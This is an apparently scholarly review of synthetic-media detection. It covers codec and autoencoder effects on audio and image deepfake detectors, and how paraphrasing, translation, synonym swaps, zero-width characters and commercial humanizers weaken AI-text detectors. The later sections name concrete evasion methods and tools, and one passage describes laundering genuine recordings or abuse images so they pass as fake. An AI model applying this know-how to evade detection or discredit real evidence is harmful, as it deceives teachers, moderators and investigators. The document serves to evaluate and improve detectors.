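Many generators that use codecs are proprietary, so developers often train detectors instead on real speech that they have passed through a codec and labelled synthetic. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested how this training affects the detection of speech that a codec has only compressed. They applied seven neural codecs to the real and synthetic files of three collections, producing 1.1 million coded files, and ran seven published detectors on them. Three of the detectors had been trained on rebuilt speech labelled synthetic. The table compares one of these, XLS-R-2B, with XLS-R-SLS, which had not been trained that way. The coded columns show the average EER across the seven codecs.

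| Collection | XLS-R-SLS, original | XLS-R-SLS, coded | XLS-R-2B, original | XLS-R-2B, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.24% | 6.21% | 0.15% | 30.23% |
| In-the-Wild | 7.46% | 25.43% | 1.32% | 27.77% |
| Fake-or-Real | 10.16% | 38.57% | 1.01% | 51.2% |

XLS-R-2B outperformed the other detector on every original collection but did worse on every coded one. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on rebuilt speech learns to treat codec traces as signs of fakery, and so flags real speech that an app has compressed. This is plausible, but the two detectors also differ in size and training data, and the researchers report only equal error rates. The mixed-pair protocol would have tested the claim directly.

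The proposed remedy, PCL-NET, trains on each utterance together with a coded copy that keeps the same label. A penalty for any difference between the network's representations of the two trains it to ignore what the codec changed. Its average EER on coded speech was 12.77%, against 28.67% for the seven published detectors. A fairer comparison is with the same network without the paired training, which averaged about 24%. Nearly all of the gain over that version came from Fake-or-Real, where the EER fell from 41.93% to 9.82%. On In-the-Wild, the EER stayed at about 23.5% for coded recordings and rose from 8.28% to 18.04% for uncompressed ones.

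Ignoring codec traces also hurts detection when the fakes come from a codec-based generator. On CodecFake+, a collection of such fakes, the paired training raised the equal error rate (EER) from 21.81% to 31.28%, while XLS-R-2B had an EER of 3.67%.

Xiao and colleagues measured this trade-off one codec at a time. They trained a detector on real speech and speech from four generators, then retrained it after replacing about half of the real clips with copies rebuilt by a single codec. They labelled the copies real in one version and synthetic in another. In testing, they always counted rebuilt real speech as real.

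| Training | EER, real speech rebuilt by the codec | EER, fakes from a generator that uses the codec |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, no copies | 24.50% | 2.75% |
| EnCodec, copies labelled real | 6.58% | 2.67% |
| EnCodec, copies labelled synthetic | 36.75% | 1.67% |
| Mimi, no copies | 31.03% | 7.50% |
| Mimi, copies labelled real | 13.17% | 14.25% |
| Mimi, copies labelled synthetic | 36.52% | 6.17% |

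Labelling EnCodec's copies as real solved most of the problem with no drawback. With Mimi, the same label nearly doubled the error on the matching fakes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to what the codecs are for, since EnCodec was built for compression while Mimi leans towards speech generation. They recommend labelling the output of generation-oriented codecs as synthetic, but in this experiment that label improved detection of the fakes by only 1.3 points and increased false alarms.

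### Photographs rebuilt by an autoencoder

Stable Diffusion can start from an existing picture, with a strength setting that controls how far the result may depart from it. At zero strength, the program skips generation and only runs the picture through its autoencoder, so the result looks almost identical to the original. Mandelli and colleagues did this to about 1,000 photographs of faces, and a detector that had not been trained on such copies labelled most of them synthetic.

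The researchers then put two detectors in sequence. The first separates untouched photographs from anything that has passed through a generator, and the second separates rebuilt photographs from fully generated images. The second detector recognised 94.8% of rebuilt photographs and mislabelled 2.9% of generated images. After the researchers shrank the images to half size, it recognised only 62.2% of rebuilt photographs at the same threshold. Its AUROC was still 0.97, so a better threshold would recover much of the loss. They tested it only on faces and left out images made at intermediate strengths.

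Some newer detectors still classify most real photographs as real after an AI autoencoder has rebuilt them, even without special training. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, tested a linear classifier on the encoder DINOv3. It classified 97.9% of real photographs as real, and 95.5% after they had passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their own DINOv3 classifier, which flagged only 0.4% to 7.9% of rebuilt photographs, but they counted this as a failure because they label rebuilt photographs as fake.

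To explain the behaviour, Cozzolino and colleagues added noise to photographs in controlled amounts and had a diffusion model remove it, which produced copies with the same visible content. The more steps the model ran, the more synthetic the copy scored. By swapping frequency bands between images, they found that the detectors relied mainly on low and middle frequencies, whereas an autoencoder leaves its traces mostly in high frequencies. The detectors therefore respond more to the diffusion process than to the autoencoder's decoder.

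*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) measures the trace left by a generator's decoder. A picture that has already come out of an autoencoder changes very little on another pass, while a fresh photograph changes more. With the generator's exact decoder, this test caught 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion while flagging 5% of real ones. With nearly identical versions of the decoder, it caught 7–42%. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) also found that detectors trained on photographs rebuilt by one autoencoder work on generators that use it but struggle with others. A trained version of Pandey's detector lost 19 to 27 points after a mild blur, or after one resize and a JPEG save.

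Pandey's test alone can't distinguish a rebuilt photograph from a generated image, since both have passed through the decoder. It could do so if combined with a detector of the kind Cozzolino and colleagues studied. A picture with the decoder's trace but a low diffusion score from the detector is probably a rebuilt photograph, provided nobody has resized it much since.

### Learned image compression

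JPEG AI, an image format standardised in February 2025, replaces JPEG's wave patterns with a neural encoder and decoder. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) compressed real and synthetic images at several bitrates and ran nine detectors on them. The table shows the published error rates averaged over the nine detectors.

| Format | Real images wrongly flagged | Synthetic images missed |
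|---|---|---|
| Original | 11% | 28% |
| JPEG AI, 1 bit per pixel | 28% | 30% |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 bits per pixel | 39% | 27% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | 72% | 14% |
| Ordinary JPEG, quality 65 | 7% | 55% |

Ordinary JPEG compression made detectors miss fakes, while JPEG AI made them flag real photographs as fake. The last JPEG AI row, at 0.12 bits per pixel, is an extreme setting that shrinks a 1920 by 1080 picture to about 31 kilobytes. Detectors also varied widely around the averages. One wrongly flagged 97% of real images even at 1 bit per pixel, while another never flagged more than 16% at any setting.

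Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector with JPEG AI versions of a fifth of its training images. Its false positive rate fell from 61% to 25% at 0.5 bits per pixel, but only from 96% to 65% at 0.12. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) describes a trace specific to the format. JPEG AI rounds the encoder's numbers before storing them, and this rounding can distinguish a compressed photograph from a generated picture.

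### Enhancement in phone cameras

Phones merge several exposures, often from several lenses, and use neural networks to reduce noise and brighten dark scenes. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that detectors will therefore flag ordinary phone pictures. They tested published detectors on a few dozen images from two recent iPhones. One frequency-based detector correctly labelled all the pictures an iPhone 13 mini took in good light, half of those the same phone took of the same scenes in poor light, and none of the pictures from an iPhone 15 Pro. Other detectors did better or failed on different pictures. The test used few images, and their sizes and formats differed from the detectors' training data, so it can't establish that enhancement caused the errors.

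von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, went on to test twelve detectors on up to 9,115 smartphone photographs from the web. When they set the thresholds on older generated images, several detectors flagged no more than 11% of the photographs. With thresholds from the NTIRE 2026 images, the rates ran from 17% to 91%. They treat this as support for the Keupers' argument, but it mostly reflects weak detectors. None had an AUROC above 0.624 on the NTIRE images, which is too low for any threshold to work well. In the pool from which they drew the photographs, only 0.03% came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the effect of current phone software remains unmeasured.

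Enhancement can also mislead other forensic tools. Portrait mode on iPhones artificially blurs the background, and *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) describes how this can lead software to attribute a picture to the wrong camera.

### Is a rebuilt recording still real?

Mandelli and colleagues class a rebuilt photograph as synthetic. Von Stryk and Keuper call an image real if a camera captured a physical scene, however the phone then processed it, and fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. Abdullah and colleagues likewise keep the label unchanged when content passes through a codec.

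The best argument for calling the output of an AI-based codec "real" is that it can still tell people what they want to know. If a journalist wants to know whether a minister said certain words, a codec that reproduces them faithfully doesn't change the answer. A neural network computes every sample of the output, but an MP3 decoder does too, and people don't consider MP3 recordings fake for that reason.

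MP3 stores a rounded version of the recorded sound, whereas a neural decoder working from 500 bits per second has to supply most of the fine detail itself. That detail is usually harmless, but a decoder might turn a mumbled word into a clear and different one, and an AI zoom might turn a blurred number plate into sharp, wrong digits. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) warns that enhancement in cameras can change a picture's meaning in this way, and proposes a method for recovering the image without the invented content.

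The content-based definition can accommodate this objection, because the wrong digits are themselves synthesised content. It is the better definition for people who rely on a detector's verdict, but it is hard for developers to apply, because a decoder's trace shows that a network rebuilt the file but not whether a word or digit changed. The definition also has no natural cutoff for Cozzolino's regenerated photographs, or for an essay that a person wrote and a language model polished.

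Sorting these files into more than two classes is more workable. Mandelli's pair of detectors already gives three. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) separates full synthesis, local tampering and retouching meant to preserve the scene, and it assesses camera traces separately from whether the scene makes sense. Cannas and colleagues expect that once most media have passed through a neural network, analysts will have to ask whether the processing had a harmful purpose. Analysts will seldom be able to tell from the file alone, since a podcaster and a forger may use the same codec.

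### Who gains from the confusion

If detectors treat rebuilt files as synthetic, people can pass off real evidence as AI-made. Someone recorded taking a bribe could run the clip through a low-rate codec, spread the copy and cite a detector's verdict that it is fake. Mandelli and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an abuser rebuilds real photographs of a child so that moderators take them for generated images and give them less attention. Rebuilding also makes the camera harder to identify. Software that picked the correct camera model out of 28 for 96% of photographs managed only 39–57% after the photographs passed through the autoencoder. Random guessing would be right only about 4% of the time, so some of the camera's trace survives, although Mandelli and colleagues liken the result to guessing.

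If detectors instead learn to accept a codec's traces, forgers who generate speech with that codec gain, as the Mimi results show.

Someone who still has the original file can produce it to expose a rebuilt copy. But leaked recordings often circulate only as copies, and the person recorded may not need to tamper with one to cast doubt on it. If a messaging app adopted a low-rate neural codec, an honest analyst's detector could flag a genuine clip as AI-made, and the politician heard on it could cite the analyst to deny that it was real.

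## Does paraphrasing hide machine-written text?

Copying text does not change it, but rewriting can weaken the evidence that a machine wrote it. A paraphraser is a program that rewrites a passage while keeping its meaning. Like a low-rate neural codec, it generates much of the output itself, so it can remove the original generator's traces and add its own. Whether this hides machine authorship depends on the detector, the paraphraser and who wrote the original.

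### How text detectors score a passage

Developers often build text classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained English encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five encoders this way. All five had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on new answers from the collection used for training, but they did worse on answers from a different collection, where one was close to guessing. The classifier RADAR was also trained against a paraphraser, which learned to rewrite machine text so that the classifier would miss it.

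Other detectors need no labelled examples. The simplest use the average surprise described earlier, which researchers often report as perplexity, or 2 raised to the average surprise in bits. Baidya and colleagues measured perplexity with the smallest GPT-2 model. ChatGPT's answers had a median perplexity of 11 and human answers 44, or about 3.5 and 5.5 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Classifying answers by perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.91.

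To correct for subject and style, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a passage with slightly altered copies of itself:

1. A separate model, T5, blanks out two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps. It does this 100 times.
2. The language model suspected of writing the passage computes the log probability of the original and of each copy.
3. The score is the original's log probability minus the copies' average, divided by the copies' standard deviation.

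If the model wrote the passage, most changes replace a likely word with a less likely one, so the altered copies are less probable than the original. If a person wrote it, changes can raise or lower the probability, and the score stays near zero. Mitchell and colleagues call this measure probability curvature, because machine text tends to lie near a peak of the model's probability function. On fake news articles from a model with 20 billion parameters, the measure gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind.

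DetectGPT has to run a model about a hundred times per passage. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the copies. At every position, a language model already assigns a probability to each possible next token, so one run is enough to calculate how probable the model's own choices would be on average. The score is

(log *p* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *p* is the passage's probability, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability that alternative choices would have had. Machine text scored about 3 and human text about 0. The method was about 340 times faster than DetectGPT and more accurate, even when the scoring model was not the one that wrote the text.

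Binoculars uses two related models. It divides the passage's surprise under one model by the surprise expected if the other model had generated the words. A low ratio suggests machine text.

### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a language model writes "The storm caused serious damage overnight", and a detector scores the four words after "storm". For simplicity, assume the scoring model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each at every position. A word's surprise is then 1 or 2 bits, and averages ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The expected total for four words is 6 bits, with a standard deviation of 1 bit, so the Fast-DetectGPT score is 6 minus the actual total. If both Binoculars models gave these probabilities, the Binoculars ratio would be the actual total divided by 6.

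| Sentence | Surprise of the four words | Total | Fast-DetectGPT score | Binoculars ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own: "The storm caused serious damage overnight" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Two synonyms swapped in: "The storm did grave damage overnight" | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase by another model: "The storm left widespread damage behind" | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
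| Person's own: "The storm wrecked our shed yesterday" | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 7 | −1 | 1.17 |
| Model's rewrite of the person's: "The storm destroyed our shed yesterday" | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

A thesaurus ignores context, so swapping in synonyms makes the sentence less predictable and removes the evidence that a model wrote it. Another language model also tends to choose words that fit the context, so its paraphrase loses only part of the original score. When a model rewrites the person's sentence, the score rises, but the rise is limited because the model has to keep the shed, which it would not have mentioned on its own. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the model's sentence and its paraphrase but not the other three.

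The example also shows that the method can fail on text that hasn't been rewritten. If a generator chose each word exactly as often as its probabilities imply, its total would average 6 bits and its score 0. The method works because chatbots at their usual settings favour the most likely words. Consistent with this, Shill and Nandi (2026) found in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but had an AUROC of only 0.43 on text from MPT, an older model that drew its words at random according to their probabilities. For eight of their nine detectors, the choice of generator changed the AUROC more than any alteration to the text did.

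### DIPPER and the early tests

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters. DIPPER learned how two people word the same paragraph by training on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels. Users can set how much the words and their order change.

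One pass of the paraphraser DIPPER, at the strongest settings tested, cut the share of GPT-2 text that DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%. An automatic measure rated the meaning as preserved in 94% of the passages. But most of the other detectors were weak before paraphrasing. OpenAI's classifier caught 21.6% of the original text and 14.8% of the paraphrased text. On text from the larger GPT-3.5, DetectGPT caught nothing at that false positive rate, with or without DIPPER. One detector, RankGen, caught more after paraphrasing, 28.5% compared with 13.5%. This was an early sign that a paraphraser can leave traces of its own.

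Krishna and colleagues also proposed that companies store everything their language models generate, so that a checker can search the archive for text with the same meaning instead of relying on word statistics. In an archive of 15 million texts, the search found 97% of paraphrases from one collection and 80% from another, at a false positive rate of 1%. The limit on AUROC derived earlier does not apply, because the search uses information outside the passage. The method can find only text from companies that keep such an archive and allow searches of it.

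In the same year, Sadasivan and colleagues fed a paraphraser's output back into it several times, a method they called recursive paraphrasing, and detection fell further. In 2024, the benchmark RAID, which has more than six million texts from 11 language models, made a single pass of DIPPER a standard test. By then, researchers commonly considered paraphrasing the most effective way to evade a text detector.

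### Why later results seem to conflict

*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) gives mixed evidence on whether repeated paraphrasing hides machine-written text. According to its summary, detectors exceed 90% accuracy on a model's direct output but "fail catastrophically" on text that has been paraphrased repeatedly. In the paper's results, however, the detector RADAR performed about equally well on both. When it had to pick out the machine sentence from pairs of one human and one machine sentence, its AUROC was 0.910 for Gemini's direct output and 0.909 after three rounds of paraphrasing. When it judged sentences one at a time, its AUROC was about 0.80 in both cases.

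Paraphrasing lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on pairs from 0.787 to 0.606. Binoculars and most of the other detectors were close to guessing even on text that had not been paraphrased, so paraphrasing could not make them much worse. They probably did this badly because the test texts were single sentences. Even RADAR caught only about 6% of the machine-written sentences at a 1% false positive rate, whether or not they had been paraphrased.

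The detectors were much better at recognizing that a model had paraphrased a sentence than at telling whether a human or a machine had written the original. When a model had paraphrased both human and machine sentences, RADAR's AUROC for telling them apart was 0.748 when they were judged in pairs and about 0.63 when they were judged singly. No detector could reliably distinguish one round of paraphrasing from three.

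Two 2026 studies report that rewriting machine text with a small chat model can make the text easier to detect. Baidya and colleagues took 200 machine-written answers from each of two collections and had Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewrite them in a more varied and informal style. They then gave the model its own output and told it to remove AI-like patterns and add small imperfections. The table shows the AUROC of their classifiers on the first collection, measured each time against the same unaltered human answers.

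| Classifier | Original | Light rewrite | Heavy second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 |

Across both collections, the light rewrite raised AUROC in nine of ten cases. DistilBERT's AUROC fell in the other, although Baidya and colleagues write that there were no exceptions. Some of the gains are too small to mean much with 200 texts. The heavy rewrite lowered AUROC in eight of ten cases, though it stayed above 0.85 in every case on the first collection.

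*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) offers weaker evidence that paraphrasing makes machine text easier to detect. Creanga and Dinu had Mistral-7B, a chat model, rewrite machine text three times in a row to make it sound more human. A RoBERTa classifier still caught 95% of the results, but its average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.949, so the text had not become easier to detect. The same classifier also flagged 76% of human-written abstracts from scientific papers, so the 95% may partly reflect a tendency to flag formal prose.

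Creanga and Dinu attribute the result to verb diversity, the number of different verbs in a text divided by its total number of verbs. It rose from 0.77 to 0.92 after rewriting, further from the human average of 0.57. But the rewritten texts averaged 18 verbs, compared with 50 before rewriting and 62 in the human texts. Shorter texts repeat fewer words, so the change may be mostly due to length.

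Differences between the detectors and rewriters explain some of the conflict in these results. DetectGPT looks for the word choices of one model, and DIPPER replaces them with wording learned from human translators. A trained classifier looks for the general style of machine prose, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral also write in that style. Baidya and colleagues suggest that a light rewrite adds the rewriter's patterns to those already there. Rewriting that isn't meant to evade detection is also a mild test. Shill and Nandi cite a paraphraser trained against detectors, which cut the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%.

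### When a person wrote the original

These two studies rewrote only machine text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, also tested what happens when a model rewrites a person's text. They used 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, from news, stories and the web, and four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each human text, each model wrote a new text on the same topic, then rewrote each of the two. The instructions for both rewrites asked for the same meaning in different words and didn't mention detectors. The table shows the share of texts flagged at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the original human texts.

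| Detector | Model's direct output | Model's output, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

Two older classifiers flagged under 3% of all the texts. The three detectors in the table worked fairly well when a model rewrote its own text, but flagged few of the human texts that a model had rewritten. A model rewriting a human text can change the phrasing but, as in the invented example, has to keep names, facts and a line of argument that it would not have chosen.

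Perrone and Romano caution that the two kinds of rewriting also differed in strength. The models changed human texts much more than they changed their own, with a normalised edit distance of 0.60 compared with 0.35 (0 means no change). The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of who wrote the original. Detection of the models' own text might have fallen further if they had rewritten it as heavily. But the difference in strength can't easily explain the low figures for human texts, because heavier rewriting should add more machine wording.

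Some detectors, such as RAIDAR, ask a model to rewrite a passage and treat a small number of changes as a sign that a machine wrote it. Perrone and Romano cite results from several fields that support the idea. But when Creanga and Dinu tried the method with T5 as the rewriter, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

### Which label is right?

Perrone and Romano count rewritten human text as something a detector should flag. By that standard, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars miss between 69% and 85% of it. If such text is considered human, the detectors wrongly flag between 15% and 31% of it, at a threshold meant to limit false positives to 1%.

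Better detectors cannot settle whether paraphrased text counts as machine-written, because the answer depends on why someone is asking. A language teacher may want to know whether the student chose the words, while a newspaper editor may want to know whether a reporter gathered the facts and may not mind if software tidied the prose. Perrone and Romano separate the origin of the content from the origin of the wording for this reason.

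The previous section favoured judging a rebuilt recording by whether its content survived. That rule suits the editor, but it only partly applies to text, because a codec aims to reproduce the speaker's exact words and a rewriter replaces them. In an essay or a poem, the wording is much of what the author contributed. As with rebuilt recordings, it is more workable to put rewritten text in a separate class, and testers need to decide how to treat that class before choosing a threshold. Counting rewritten text as either human or machine-written can make the same detector look poor or dangerous.

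Current detectors are more useful to the teacher than to the editor because they respond mainly to wording. Zha and colleagues found that they were poor at identifying whose content a model had rewritten.

### Paraphrasing both classes

Ordinary writers also use paraphrasers, grammar checkers and translation software, so text detectors need to be tested on altered human writing as well as altered machine text. Shill and Nandi did this for nine detectors, using 11 kinds of alteration from the RAID benchmark. They used half of the unaltered human documents to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, and measured everything on the other half. The table shows results for six of the detectors before and after one pass of the paraphraser DIPPER.

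| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, machine text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | Machine text caught, unaltered | Machine text caught, paraphrased | Paraphrased human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
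| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

Paraphrasing only the machine text with DIPPER raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, but paraphrasing both the human and machine text lowered it for all nine. This would be expected if DIPPER leaves its own traces, which help to identify machine text when only that text has been paraphrased. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT flag 14% and 20% of the paraphrased human text, while Perrone and Romano found rates of 15% and 31% with different rewriters. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same paraphraser to both kinds of text cannot add evidence about which was machine-written.

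All nine detectors also caught less machine text after paraphrasing at the fixed threshold, including the five whose one-sided AUROC rose. DIPPER made the scores of machine texts more alike. Raising the lowest scores increases AUROC because those texts then outrank more human ones, but the number caught at a strict threshold depends on the highest scores. Judged by one-sided AUROC alone, Binoculars would appear to detect machine text better after DIPPER paraphrased it.

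Replacing words with synonyms weakened probability-based detectors more than DIPPER did. RAID's version, which changes about a fifth of the words, cut the share of machine text that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%, and Fast-DetectGPT's from 69% to 22%. It also preserved the meaning better than DIPPER by an automatic measure. It hardly affected AUROC for the trained classifiers, and it caused no rise in false accusations because it made human text less predictable too. This matches the invented sentence, whose score fell to zero after two synonym swaps.

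The gap between one-sided and two-sided results was widest for zero-width characters, which readers can't see but which break words into unfamiliar pieces. When Shill and Nandi inserted them only into machine text, the AUROC of average log-likelihood rose from 0.75 to nearly 1. When they inserted them into human text as well, the AUROC was 0.58, and the detector flagged 98% of the human documents. Deleting the characters before scoring restored every detector's normal performance.

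Across RAID and a second collection, AUROC rose for 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration when only one class of text, human or machine-written, was altered. None had a significant gain when both classes were altered in the same way.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

If paraphrasing leaves traces, a detector could paraphrase every document itself and score the paraphrase. A forger who adjusts a text until a detector misses it still cannot control what the detector's own paraphraser will write. Shill and Nandi tested the idea on 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents, with five paraphrases of each document.

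| | Original documents | Five paraphrases of each |
|---|---|---|
| Average Fast-DetectGPT score, machine text | 4.56 | −0.50 |
| Average Fast-DetectGPT score, human text | −0.24 | −1.68 |
| Difference | 4.80 | 1.18 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The defence also failed on the documents it was meant to help with. For machine text that had already been paraphrased, scoring the document directly gave an AUROC of 0.96, while scoring new paraphrases of it gave 0.77. With log-likelihood as the score, AUROC on the unaltered documents fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

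Paraphrasing replaces much of the wording that the detector scores, so most of the difference between human and machine text disappears. The test used only 200 original documents, and other paraphrasers might do better. DIPPER moved human text towards the machine side in the earlier test, but the scores of human text fell in this one, so the effect varies with the set-up.

### Translation and length

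Translating a text into another language and back also rewrites it. Creanga and Dinu translated machine text from English through French and German and back to English, and their classifier missed only 2% of it. Shill and Nandi's results show that a high catch rate after translation needs checking against translated human text. On their second collection, translating only the machine text raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. When the human text was translated too, the AUROC was 0.55 and RADAR flagged 37% of the human documents. Someone who drafts in another language and uses translation software risks being wrongly flagged in the same way.

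Short texts are harder to judge even when nobody has rewritten them. Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy rose steadily as they lengthened the passages. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, add that a fully generated text also contains sentences that a person could equally have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". Let α be the share of such sentences and δ the total variation distance between human sentences and the machine's remaining ones. If the sentences are independent, the number that the best possible detector needs grows in proportion to

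1 / ((1 − α)² δ²)

With no human-like sentences, the formula reduces to the 1/TV² rule given earlier. If half the sentences are human-like, the detector needs four times as many sentences. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that human-like sentences carry no evidence, but it explains why a detector needs a much longer document when a person's sentences are mixed with a model's.

Short texts affect detectors differently. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT caught 32% of machine texts instead of 72%, but still wrongly flagged only about 1% of human ones. Binoculars was stable at every length. RADAR caught 74% of machine texts instead of 24%, but it also wrongly flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts.

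## How do commercial text detectors fare against tools sold to defeat them?

Humanizers are online tools that rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) report in *DAMAGE* that sellers aim them mainly at students, but also at marketers who want to get bulk AI-written blog posts past search engines. At the time, two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store of customised chatbots were humanizers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that one seller, Undetectable AI, advertises more than 22 million users and offers a refund if a detector flags the rewritten text.

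Some humanizers are language models with instructions or extra training to write like a person. Others follow fixed rules and mostly swap words for synonyms.

### A detector trained on humanized text

Masrour, Emi and Spero work at Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and sorted them into three tiers by how fluent and faithful the output was. The worst tools added invented citations, strings of question marks and unreadable sentences. When the language model GPT-4o compared passages before and after rewriting, it rated the rewritten version better 26% of the time for top-tier tools and 3% for bottom-tier tools.

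They then tested five detectors on student essays, many by people learning English, and on AI-written essays on the same topics and of the same lengths. The first three results columns use each detector's normal threshold. The last uses a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 5% of human essays.

| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays flagged | Humanized AI essays caught, 5% threshold |
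|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 28.2% |
| RADAR | 70.7% | 79.3% | 51.9% | 5.1% |
| Pangram Labs' baseline | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% | 95.7% |
| DAMAGE | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |

The last two rows show the company's own research models, both built on a language model with 12 billion parameters. Only DAMAGE was trained on humanized text, which made up less than 1% of its data. The researchers humanized both AI and human documents and kept the label "human" on the human ones, so that the model would not learn to treat a humanizer's traces as proof of AI authorship.

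At the normal thresholds, this training seems to raise the share of humanized essays caught from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.3% to 3.4%. When both models wrongly flag 5% of human essays, the shares of humanized essays they catch differ by less than three percentage points. Much of the gain therefore probably came from a shift in scores, and a lower threshold would have had the same effect. Masrour and colleagues do not compare the models at the much lower false positive rate that a school would want.

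They also trained a humanizer to beat DAMAGE, using rewritten essays that had already evaded it. DAMAGE still caught 93.2% of 2,000 essays from this tool at its normal threshold. They made only one attempt, though, and an attacker could keep trying. Shill and Nandi cite a paraphraser that was trained against detectors and left other detectors catching almost nothing. In 2026 the publication Indicator exploited a weakness in Pangram's commercial detector and got it to label 86% of 588 purpose-built AI samples as human. The journalist was still fairly impressed by how well the detector held up overall.

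### A newer humanizer

Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame got a very different result in 2026. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The language model Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract twice, once with access to the full article and once without, and also wrote a new one from the article alone. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored all of these abstracts before and after Undetectable AI rewrote them. The table covers the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015, which predate ChatGPT.

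| Share flagged as AI | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts rewritten by Gemini without the article | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstracts written by Gemini | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All three AI versions, after humanizing | 1.5% | 4.0% |

In 2025, Masrour and colleagues put Undetectable AI in their bottom tier because it produced poorly written text with typos. A later version got nearly everything past the detector sold by their own company. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some of those that evaded detection may have been text that no journal would accept.

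### Do humanized texts keep their facts?

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked more closely whether rewriting preserved meaning. A public leaderboard runs commercial humanizers on the same AI-written texts each month and publishes the output, along with scores from seven commercial detectors. The October 2026 data covered 11 humanizers and 33 texts, including essays, business emails and news articles. A program listed the numbers, names and quoted passages in each text and checked whether the rewritten versions kept them.

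Each tool changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of the 20 texts that contained something to check. Quotations were the least well preserved. No tool kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word, but nine of the 15 were sample phrases, terms or questions, which can be reworded without making the text false. The tools altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of documents, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least 20%.

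Twenty texts per tool is a small sample. Other AI systems, not people, checked the program's work, and the stricter of the two checks found that about one in six of the alterations it reported was wrong. The program also misses errors where a correct number is attached to the wrong thing. The tools that evaded detectors best tended to keep fewer facts, but the correlation of −0.46 was too uncertain to establish a trade-off.

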